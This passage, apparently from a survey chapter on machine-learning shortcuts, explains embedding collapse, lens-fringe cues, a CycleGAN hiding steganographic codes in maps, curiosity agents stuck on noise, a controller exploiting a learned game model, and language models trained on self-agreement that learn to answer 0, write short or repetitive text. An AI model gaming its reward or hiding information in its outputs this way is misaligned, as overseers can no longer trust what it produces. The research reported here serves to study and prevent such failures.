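Without a penalty, accuracy was 18.8%. The argument about gradients was right, but the choice makes almost no difference at the default weight. Penalising the standard deviation mainly gives a margin for error in setting the weight, because it keeps working at weights 35 to 130 times lower. Collapse is also hard to diagnose near the limit. At a weight of 0.01, the runs that eventually succeeded looked just like collapsing ones for about 50 of their 300 training rounds.

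### Do the newest methods rule out collapse?

Many recent systems of this kind are *joint-embedding predictive architectures*, or JEPAs, which predict the embedding of one view from that of another, or the embedding of the next moment in a video from that of an earlier one. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare earlier safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole and replace them with one term, SIGReg. This term pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto many random lines and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. A constant encoder gets a large penalty because its embeddings all project to a single point on each line. Balestriero and LeCun say their method eliminates collapse by construction.

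That description is too strong for training in practice. Besides collapsing completely, embeddings can undergo *dimensional collapse*, in which they vary in only some of the available directions. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 artificial embeddings to 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. 90% of the batches then passed as isotropic on the statistical test behind SIGReg, and all of them passed when 48 of the 64 dimensions were used.

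The reason is sampling noise. If the embeddings fill only r of d dimensions, their variance differs from one random line to another, and the size of this difference, itself measured as a variance, is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

For 48 of 64 dimensions, this is about 0.010. But a batch of n isotropic embeddings also shows random differences of about 2/n, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the two are hard to tell apart. With a batch of 1,024, the noise falls to 0.002 and the test rejects the collapsed batches. Adding more random lines does not help.

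These were artificial batches, but Das and Chaudhari also found that encoders trained with LeJEPA effectively used far fewer dimensions than were available. They do not think this is entirely bad. Matching the views encourages the encoder to give ambiguous pictures shorter embeddings than clear ones. They argue that this difference is useful, but an isotropic Gaussian would not allow it. An uneven cloud of embeddings is therefore not always a shortcut. Das and Chaudhari's own regulariser detects low-dimensional batches more reliably but lets length depend on direction. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

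When a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, is trained to predict embeddings, it can do so perfectly by giving every situation the same embedding, as *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out. Training therefore needs some protection against this collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model directly from pixels using only a prediction error and a term that keeps the embeddings Gaussian, and claims provable guarantees against collapse.

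In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on four control tasks at once and found that the penalty term did not protect the whole network. Such models often have an encoder followed by a smaller network, the projector, and the penalty applies to the projector's output. The projector subtracts the average of each batch, so if the encoder adds the same large vector to every embedding, the projector removes it and neither the penalty nor the prediction error changes. After one pass through the data, differences between inputs made up only 3–5% of the total squared size of the encoder's embeddings.

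With one software implementation of the network's attention layers, five of ten runs collapsed and the other five degraded. With another, all ten degraded. When Sun and colleagues added a term that acts directly on the encoder, none of the ten runs collapsed or degraded, and the success rate after one pass rose from 31.9% to 65.0%. These results are consistent with a theorem about the embeddings that the penalty measures, but they show that the theorem's guarantee does not extend to the layer before them.

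An encoder can avoid collapse and still mix together the separate causes of a scene. *I Act Therefore I Am* describes embeddings that do this while retaining all the information about the scene. Such an encoder would not suit a designer who wanted one number for a robot's position and another for its speed.

### Finding a patch by its coloured fringes

In some self-supervised tasks, a network cannot do well by always giving the same output. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut pairs of neighbouring square patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. A network that recognises a cat's ear and a cat's nose can predict that the nose is below the ear. The researchers expected that a network would have to learn about objects to do well.

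"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" describes precautions against shortcuts in a task where a network predicts the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. The paper rejects an easier task, spotting a patch from a different photograph, because differences in colour and lighting would give the answer away. It also leaves a gap of about half a patch between neighbours, so that edges and textures don't continue directly from one to the other, and shifts each patch at random by up to seven pixels in case long lines cross the gap.

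The network also used a shortcut created by the camera lens. Lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which is called *chromatic aberration*. In some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre relative to the red and blue, leaving green and magenta fringes. The fringes vary with a patch's position in the photograph, so a network that detects them can locate both patches and work out their relative position without recognising anything in the patches.

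Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they searched for patches that the network considered similar. Some matches had nothing in common except their position in the photograph. To confirm that the fringes carried information about position, they trained a network to predict the exact position of a single patch. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

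One remedy was to remove the colour difference between green and magenta. The method subtracts from each pixel the part of its colour that lies along the direction (−1, 2, −1) in red, green and blue. A slightly green pixel of (100, 130, 100), for example, becomes the grey (110, 110, 110). This raised the position error from 0.255 to 0.321, removing much but not all of the advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may be legitimate, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph. The other remedy was to replace two of the three colour channels, chosen at random, with faint noise.

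The patch task proved useful once the researchers had made these changes. They went on to train the network to find objects in photographs, and with the second remedy its average precision was 46.3%. The same design scored 39.8% without the patch task, and a network first trained on labelled pictures scored 54.2%. The researchers do not report a result with the fringes left in, so how much harm the shortcut caused is unknown. Still, they had thought carefully about shortcuts and missed one that people hardly see, which shows how hard it is to anticipate every cue.

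### Hidden codes in a generated map

The lens fringes were already in the photographs, but a system can also create its own cues when one part of it produces the data that another part reads. The network that converted aerial photographs into street maps and back did this. It was a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched pairs.

A CycleGAN trains two translators together. In this case F turned photographs into maps and G turned maps into photographs. Two further networks, called discriminators, try to tell the translators' pictures from real ones, which pushes F to produce convincing maps. This alone would not make the map correspond to the photograph, because F could draw a convincing map of somewhere else. Training therefore also reduces the *cycle-consistency* error

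‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y is a map. A photograph that becomes a map and then a photograph again should come back unchanged.

A translation that hides no extra information cannot achieve this, because a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Suppose four roofs with different patterns of dots all appear on a map as the same grey rectangle. A translator given only the rectangle has to guess, and will restore the right pattern one time in four. If F instead gives each pattern a slightly different shade of grey, G can restore it every time. The discriminator will not penalise this if the shades are close enough to those of a real map.

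Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such a code in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The model reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although the roof was plain grey on the map. When they increased the map's contrast, faint variations appeared in areas that had looked blank.

They then tested what the reconstruction depended on. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too weak for people to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any stronger noise could. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Changes that varied gradually across the map had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern rather than in the visible streets and buildings.

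Chu and colleagues could also manipulate the code. They pasted a tree into a photograph of a field at one place, then at another, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed field contained both trees. They could also make G produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map, which is a security risk as well as a failure of translation.

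Better training would make this problem worse, as it would for the boat in the lagoon, because a map with the hidden code scores higher than a map without it can. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel where F can store the missing details, which would reduce the benefit of hiding them in the picture. Adding noise to the maps during training might also help by erasing a faint code, but the translator could learn a stronger one.

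### Curiosity and the noisy television

Agents that act in the world can choose their own data, and this creates another kind of shortcut. In many tasks the ordinary reward is too rare to learn from. An agent that gets a reward only at the exit of a maze may never reach it by random movement. Researchers therefore add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself:

total reward = external reward + β × intrinsic reward,

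where β sets how much curiosity counts. A common choice for the intrinsic reward is the agent's prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and the reward is the squared difference between the prediction and the observation. In a familiar corridor the predictions are accurate and the reward is close to zero, so the agent looks for places that it does not yet understand.

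This works only if more experience can remove the error. Suppose the next observation is a predictable value g plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared error of a prediction p is then

(g − p)² + σ².

Learning removes the prediction error that comes from what the agent doesn't yet know, but not the error that comes from randomness. For a fair die, the best prediction is always 3.5, and its average squared error is about 2.92. An agent rewarded for squared error therefore still receives an average of 2.92 per roll after watching a million rolls, but gets no reward from a maze it has fully explored.

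A curious agent that comes across a television showing static may watch it indefinitely. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. The remote control attracts the agent more strongly, because it lets the agent produce surprises at any time.

An agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red got stuck in much the same way. Its designer, Whidden, told Dharna and colleagues that the agent earned a reward for each new screen. The program stored small copies of past screens, much like the archive in novelty search, and gave the reward when the current screen differed enough from all of them. The reward worked at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. It then stopped at a spot in the starting town with animated water,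 flowers and people walking about. The animations combined in so many ways that the screen kept counting as new, and staying there was easier than travelling to the next town.

Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from past screens to earn a reward. The agent then explored the rest of the map. This simple fix worked because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did. It would not work for a television that filled the screen with static, since each picture would differ from the last as much as a new town does. Dharna and colleagues consider having the agent observe objects, such as "flowers", rather than exact pixels. They warn that the same problem may return at this higher level, with the agent looking for new combinations of objects.

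### Can newer curiosity methods ignore noise?

Hou and colleagues reward the agent for improving its predictions. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is

expected error before the update − error now,

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. For the die, the error is about 2.92 before and after, so the average reward is zero. In a new part of a maze, the error falls as the agent learns, and the reward stays positive until there is nothing left to learn.

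They compared this method with several others in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. One version of the simulation gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers, like a remote control for a noisy television. The table gives the share of possible states that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
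|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error for features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Rewarding improvement clearly made the agent less sensitive to noise, but noise still affected it, and several other methods explored more when there was no noise. In the noisy version, it outperformed disagreement by only six percentage points, and its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points), so five runs are not enough to tell which of the two is better there.

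Researchers introduced the method in the last row partly to ignore noise. It predicts only the features of the world that the agent's actions affect, which excludes leaves blowing in the wind. But in this experiment the agent's action produces the random numbers, which may be why the method failed to ignore them.

The improvement-based method reached about 1,348 of the 2,176 places in a three-dimensional maze, on average across versions with and without noise, which was 7.6% more than the next best method. In the Atari game Space Invaders, its score fell by 3.9% when idle actions produced random pictures, while the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score.

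Giving an agent a goal only partly protects it from distraction by noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment in a maze of four rooms, one of which contained a constantly changing random number. An agent trained to reach a particular goal lost about 8% of its success rate. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting a fixed random network lost about 11%, and spent two to four times as long in the noisy room. It also covered 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the first agent. The random number multiplied the states in the noisy room, so an agent could raise its coverage by staying there. Coverage is a common measure of exploration, but in a noisy environment a high score can reflect behaviour that researchers want to avoid.

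Rewarding a network for improving its predictions may also create loopholes. A network that forgets one room while studying another could earn a reward for relearning the first. This is only a possibility, but designers would have reason to check for it in long training runs.

### The dark room

Some theories of the brain propose the opposite signal. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, living things act so as to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation o, for an agent with a model m of the world, is

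−log p(o | m),

so observations that the model considers unlikely are more surprising. (Free energy is an upper limit on surprise that an agent can compute more easily.) Critics objected that the best way to avoid surprise is to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing happens in it, so every prediction comes true. Real animals do not do this, and they would starve if they did.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). They argue that surprise depends on the model, and that evolution has given animals models in which they move around, eat and meet a varied world. An animal with such a model finds a dark room surprising and leaves, and only a creature adapted to dark rooms would be content to stay.

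To test this reply, suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. Constant darkness then has an average surprise of 3.32 bits per observation, a world that is light nine-tenths of the time has 0.47, and a room where the light is always on has 0.15. The animal should therefore leave the dark room, but it should prefer the lit room to the world that is sometimes dark. Its model would need richer expectations to send it outdoors, for instance that light and dark alternate or that food follows a search.

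The reply also works only if some of the animal's expectations stay more or less fixed. If the animal updated its model freely, a long stay in the dark would raise the probability its model assigns to darkness towards 1, and its surprise would fall towards zero.

In a machine, fixed expectations of this kind reintroduce a prescribed outcome. Minimising −log p(o) is the same as maximising log p(o), so a fixed p works like a reward. An engineer who builds a robot with a fixed expectation of a full battery has specified that outcome, even if they call it a prediction in the code. The robot may still find its own way to recharge, so in terms of the four degrees of specification it has a score but no prescribed form of solution. It can also take the shortcuts that any score allows; for example, a robot that expects to see light could park in front of a lamp.

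Animals are different because their expectations came from natural selection rather than a designer, and selection favoured ancestors whose expectations kept them alive. The reply by Friston and colleagues is therefore a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of animals, but it explains their behaviour mostly by the process that supplied the expectations rather than by surprise. It offers little help to an engineer who wants useful behaviour from surprise alone.

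### Exploiting a learned world

An agent can also train inside a predictive model, which saves time because a neural network may run faster than the environment it imitates. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress the frames of a game based on Doom and another to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the predicted game to survive for as long as possible while monsters threw fireballs.

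In early experiments by Ha and Schmidhuber, a controller trained inside a learned model of a game found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither happens in the real game. The controller had learned to stay in situations where the model's predictions were wrong. Dharna and colleagues quote Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation that the controller could read the model's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

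The remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. The model assigns probabilities to several possible next moments and draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.1, the model nearly always chose the most likely continuation, and the monsters failed to shoot. An agent trained at this setting survived an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where an agent that moved at random lasted 210.

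At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one. The agent survived for 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 that counted as solving the task. The added randomness made the model's errors too unreliable to exploit. Too much randomness made learning harder, and at a temperature of 1.30 the real score fell to 753. Scores inside the model were highest at the temperature where the agent did worst in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test their agents in the real game to find the best setting.

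## What happens when a language model is trained to agree with itself?

A language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time, can compute its own reward from how often its answers agree. Developers usually improve such models at mathematics by reinforcement learning with known answers. The model writes a solution, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and training makes successful solutions more likely. Supplying the correct answers is expensive and gets harder as models approach expert level. Label-free reinforcement learning instead treats the model's most common answer as correct.

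### Voting on the answer

Suppose a model is given the problem 17 × 24 and writes eight solutions. Five end in 408, two in 398 and one in 418. The training program takes the most common answer, 408, as the *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for the correct answer. It gives a reward of 1 to the five solutions that end in 408 and 0 to the other three, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the five more likely. It repeats this process on other problems, sampling new solutions from the updated model each time. If five solutions had ended in 398, the program would have rewarded 398 instead.

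The method relies on wrong answers varying more than correct ones. Mistakes in a multiplication, for example, seldom all lead to the same number. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an early success with a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. Training on its own votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%.

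The selecting signal here is agreement, however, and a model can agree with itself perfectly without getting anything right.

### What repeated voting does to one problem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated voting leads. They start from a common training objective,

expected reward − β × divergence from the current model,

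where the divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers move, and β sets the cost of moving them. Let p be the majority answer's current share, meaning the probability that the model gives it. If the reward stays fixed, the policy that maximises this objective gives the majority answer a new share p′, where

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, this factor is about 2.72. A majority answer with a share of 0.60 has odds of 1.5. Over three rounds, its odds rise to 4.08, 11.1 and 30.1, and its share rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97.

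Real training takes one small step per round and covers only part of this distance. If a step covered a tenth of it, the share would go from 0.60 to 0.62 instead of 0.80. He et al. prove that the share still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance. They call this *sharpening* because training concentrates the model's probability on an answer it already preferred.

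The result was checked on four problems, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. On one problem, the most common answer began with a share of 12.7%. That made it the "majority" answer, which needs only more votes than any other. The answer's share rose to 39.4% by step 10, 91.1% by step 20 and 99.8% by step 50.

The assumption that the majority answer never changes is less likely to hold in ordinary training, which might sample only eight answers per problem. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the second will win outright in about a quarter of such votes. Training could therefore push the model towards either answer when the two start out nearly tied.

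Sharpening can help, since a model that gets a problem right 60% of the time will end up getting it right almost every time. But if each problem sharpened separately towards its initial majority answer, accuracy would settle at the share of problems where that answer was right. The theorem can therefore explain why accuracy rises and then levels off, but not why a model ends up wrong about nearly everything.

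### Rise and fall

Accuracy did fall in experiments by He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematical problems. They tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the agreement reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, and the reward matched the truth less and less often.

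The researchers then varied the randomness of the sampling, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the choices that had made training most stable, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

They conclude that settings affect when collapse happens but not whether it happens. Their evidence supports this well for the model they tuned so thoroughly, but less well for models in general. In another experiment, a model already trained on a stronger model's written reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% for the whole run. It might have collapsed later, but the experiment does not show that.

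Other self-generated rewards failed in different ways. One was the total probability of the model's solution, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If every token has a probability of 0.95, a solution of 20 tokens has a probability of about 0.36 and one of 200 tokens has about 0.00004, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards averaged the model's certainty over all the tokens, which removes the advantage of brevity. But repeated text is easy to predict, so the model raised its average by repeating itself. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with a reward for moving each prediction away from an even spread over all possible tokens.

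He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the averaged certainty rewards, to see whether early gains came from correcting mistakes. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found an especially clear case of collapse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then began to give 0 as its final answer to every question. Because all its sampled answers agreed, it received the full reward.

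The paper includes two of the model's solutions from step 846. In one, the model had to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated that this required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then again answered 0. The vote compared only final answers, so the model could reason correctly and still give an answer that didn't follow from its reasoning. The image encoders that gave every picture the same embedding had found much the same solution, but these two examples suggest that the language model could still do some of the reasoning that its final answers no longer used.

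### Why many problems collapse together

Whether the model collapses depends strongly on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

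This is odd, because more data usually makes learning safer. The sharpening theorem doesn't explain it, since it treats each problem separately. Ding (2026) argues in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that the problems affect one another through the parameters they share.

Ding's simplest model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The learner's preference on problem i is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that it answers +. A positive logit favours + and a negative one favours −. The logit has two parts:

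zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects them. In a language model, v could stand for a tendency that influences all answers, such as favouring a particular number.

Suppose the learner samples three answers per problem and rewards the majority. If p is the probability of +, the average push on the logit is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

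Training pushes the learner towards whichever answer it is already more likely to give. The push is weak when p is close to 0, one half or 1.

Suppose two problems have logits of 0.5 and −0.5. Their pushes are 0.058 and −0.058, so they cancel in v. If random noise shifts both logits up by 0.1, to 0.6 and −0.4, the pushes become 0.067 and −0.047, which add up to 0.020. Training therefore moves v further in the same direction, and the shift grows.

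When the learner is already confident, a population of problems resists a common shift. If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same shift produces pushes of 0.076 and −0.084, and the total of −0.008 moves v back. The population amplifies the shift only when the logits are smaller than about 1.32 in magnitude, the point at which the learner gives its preferred answer 79% of the time.

Whether the shift changes any answers depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast the individual problems sharpen. Each training step uses a batch of limited size, so in a training set of N problems, each problem's own parameter gets fewer updates as N increases, and sharpening proceeds at a rate proportional to 1/N. Every batch contributes to the shared parameter, regardless of N. A larger training set therefore keeps the problems undecided for longer, which gives the common shift more time to grow. If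 it grows enough to overturn the problems that lean towards the other answer before they become confident, every problem ends up with the same answer.

### A critical number of problems

Ding derives the number of problems above which this happens:

N_c ≈ Λ / (λ² G), where G = ln[F* / F(a)].

Here a is the initial confidence, meaning the starting size of the logits, and F* is the maximum value of F, about 0.0962. The threshold Λ is how much the shift must grow, on a logarithmic scale, before it overturns answers. Λ depends on the size of the initial noise and was about 2.6 in Ding's simulations.

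With an initial confidence of 0.5, the learner gives its preferred answer 62% of the time and F(a) is 0.0576. G is then ln(0.0962/0.0576), or 0.514. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number is

2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506.

In the simulations, the transition occurred at 536 for these values. The threshold of 2.6 came from the same set of simulations, so this agreement is not an independent test. It is more impressive that roughly the same threshold worked across different couplings and confidences, whose critical numbers ranged from 60 to 8,740.

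In the formula, doubling the coupling to 0.2 reduces the critical number to about 126. Raising the initial confidence to 1, so that the learner gives its preferred answer 73% of the time, increases it to about 4,500. If the learner initially gives its preferred answer more than 79% of the time, the model predicts no collapse for any number of problems. When Ding trained learners this confident for up to ten times as long as usual, their preferred answers didn't change on any problem.

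The figure of 506 is close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse. This is probably a coincidence, since the coupling of 0.1 is a setting in a simulation and nobody has measured the corresponding value in their language model.

### Testing the theory in a small network

Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer that read six digits and predicted whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly on correct answers, then switched to majority votes over three samples. In the runs that collapsed, the agreement reward went to 1 and accuracy on new problems fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

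Ding removed the shared direction by having the network process each set of digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracting the second output from the first. A parameter change that raises every output by the same amount then cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, even with 2,048 problems. When Ding added back a strong shared parameter, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results show that the shared direction caused the collapse in this network.

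The theory was much less successful at forecasting. Ding measured the couplings in each network before label-free training and used them to predict whether most runs would collapse. The best method was right for 71% of the combinations of network and training-set size, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The method ranked the runs fairly well by risk but underestimated how high the risk was. One network that appeared almost perfectly safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the problem is that the theory treats the couplings as fixed, but in some networks they changed considerably during training.

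Ding also tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did when it was large enough. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned to divide the inputs into two equal groups by a rule unrelated to the task. The bonus had blocked the strongest shared direction, and training followed the next strongest. A designer who checked only the balance of the answers would have missed this failure.

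Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible but untested explanation of what He and colleagues saw. To test it, someone would need to measure such a model's coupling and confidence, then check whether they predict the number of problems at which it collapses.

### Can wrong votes teach the right thing?

Training a model on wrong majority answers doesn't necessarily damage it. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it on those. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, but the model had improved on two sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

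Their explanation is that small training sets are stable because the model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 ordinary problems, the model had diverged from the original about half as much as it did with 512. This may explain why the model did not collapse, but not why training on wrong answers improved it.

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation based on whole batches. A training step adds up the updates from many problems, and all of them change the same parameters. They found that at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem. The effect of many wrong votes depends on whether their errors point in the same direction.

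Suppose 100 wrong votes each add an error of length 1 to the update. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and their sum has a length of about 10. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of 100. The useful part of the update, which the problems have in common, grows in proportion to the batch, as shared errors do. In a large batch it can therefore outweigh unrelated errors even when they are frequent, but enlarging the batch does not make it larger relative to shared errors.

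To test this, Wilson and colleagues used the same solutions to compute two updates for each of five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, one based on majority votes and the other on true answers. After they corrected for the randomness in the choice of problems, the directions of the two updates were indistinguishable. In the first training batch of one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update based on votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

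They also deliberately corrupted the true rewards, either by flipping them at random or by flipping those of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table compares the direction of each update with the direction of the update from uncorrupted rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one.

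| Rewards flipped (approximate) | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values can slightly exceed 1 because they are estimates. Random reward errors mainly shorten the update. If each reward has a 30% chance of flipping, the expected update keeps its direction but is 40% of its original length.

These training runs covered only about 20 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable run failed only after 1,000 or so, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of collapse. Ding's theory also suggests that both results could hold, because errors may start out unrelated and become aligned as a small shared bias grows. Once a model answers 0 to everything, its errors have a great deal in common. Wilson and colleagues found a slight sign of such alignment over nine consecutive steps, where errors accumulated a little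 faster than unrelated ones would.

Training with true answers still worked better, even in these short runs. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the model's majority answers was 74.7% before training, 77.2% after 20 steps with voting and 84.5% after 20 steps with true answers. A single update based on voting can move the model in the right direction, but voting can still improve it less than verification does over a whole run.

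Models also differ in how much error they can tolerate. Rahman and colleagues replaced true answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, but Llama models, which had less specialised preparation for these subjects, did worse once the share reached 50%.

### Remedies for self-training

The simplest precaution is to train on few problems. He and colleagues recommend majority voting for *test-time training*, in which a model adapts to the problems it has to solve. When a model was trained this way on 40 competition problems, its accuracy rose and then held steady, and it also improved on a different competition. This suits someone who wants better answers to a particular set of questions, but not someone who wants to keep improving a model with more and more unlabelled data.

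Preparing the model first also helps. Rahman and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had not benefited from voting and trained copies of it on the same 43,500 mathematical problems. Some copies got solutions with the reasoning written out, and others got only the final solutions. Voting then improved the copies trained on the reasoning, and the gains were larger if the model had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Voting did not help the copies trained only on final solutions.

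He and colleagues propose using the collapse as a measurement. They recorded the training step at which the reward matched the truth less than 1% of the time, which ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models in a deliberately harsh setting. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training in full. They say the test needs no true answers, but their definition of collapse compares the reward with the truth, so it seems to need at least some.

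Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, change the vote. The model first answers a problem several times as usual. A temporary copy of it then takes one training step that makes its most confident choices less likely, and answers again. If an answer has a share p₀ of the first vote and p₁ of the second, its score is the harmonic mean,

2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

which is high only when both shares are reasonably high. Suppose a popular wrong answer falls from 60% to 10% between the two votes, while the correct answer stays at 30%. Their scores are 0.17 and 0.30, so the correct answer wins even though it lost the first vote.

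The table gives average accuracy over eight tests, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Dual Consensus | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

The gain over ordinary voting is large for the Llama model and small for the others, and most of it may not come from the new vote. Du and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the largest model. Going back to a simple majority vote reduced average accuracy on five of the tests only from 56.3% to 56.0%. Accuracy fell to 53.4% when they removed the rule that leaves the second set of answers out of the parameter updates until the model agrees with itself more than half the time. They acknowledge that if a bias is strong enough to survive the temporary change, both votes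 will select the same wrong answer and training will reinforce it.

External verification could avoid this limit, because it does not depend on which answers the model already favours. He and colleagues explored the idea with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. They asked the model to judge its own solutions and rewarded it for those it accepted. This worked much better than one of the rewards for certainty. Around step 200 the model began to exploit its own judgement and the reward became less accurate, but the reward's accuracy then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

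They present this as evidence that external rewards can overcome the limits of training on self-agreement. But the checker was the model itself, so its checks were not independent of the learner, and an untuned version of the model succeeded with only one of the two checking instructions they tried. The experiment shows that self-training can last longer when answers are easy to check. A program that did the arithmetic would have tested external verification more fairly.

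## What do many interacting learners settle on that nobody designed?

When many learners interact, each is part of the environment the others learn in. A designer can usually set only each learner's rule or reward. The group's behaviour depends on how these combine, so the group may settle on something that no rule or reward describes.

### Growing a picture from one cell

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that repeatedly update themselves based on the states of their immediate neighbours. In a *neural cellular automaton*, every cell uses the same small neural network as its update rule. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev and colleagues trained such systems to draw pictures.

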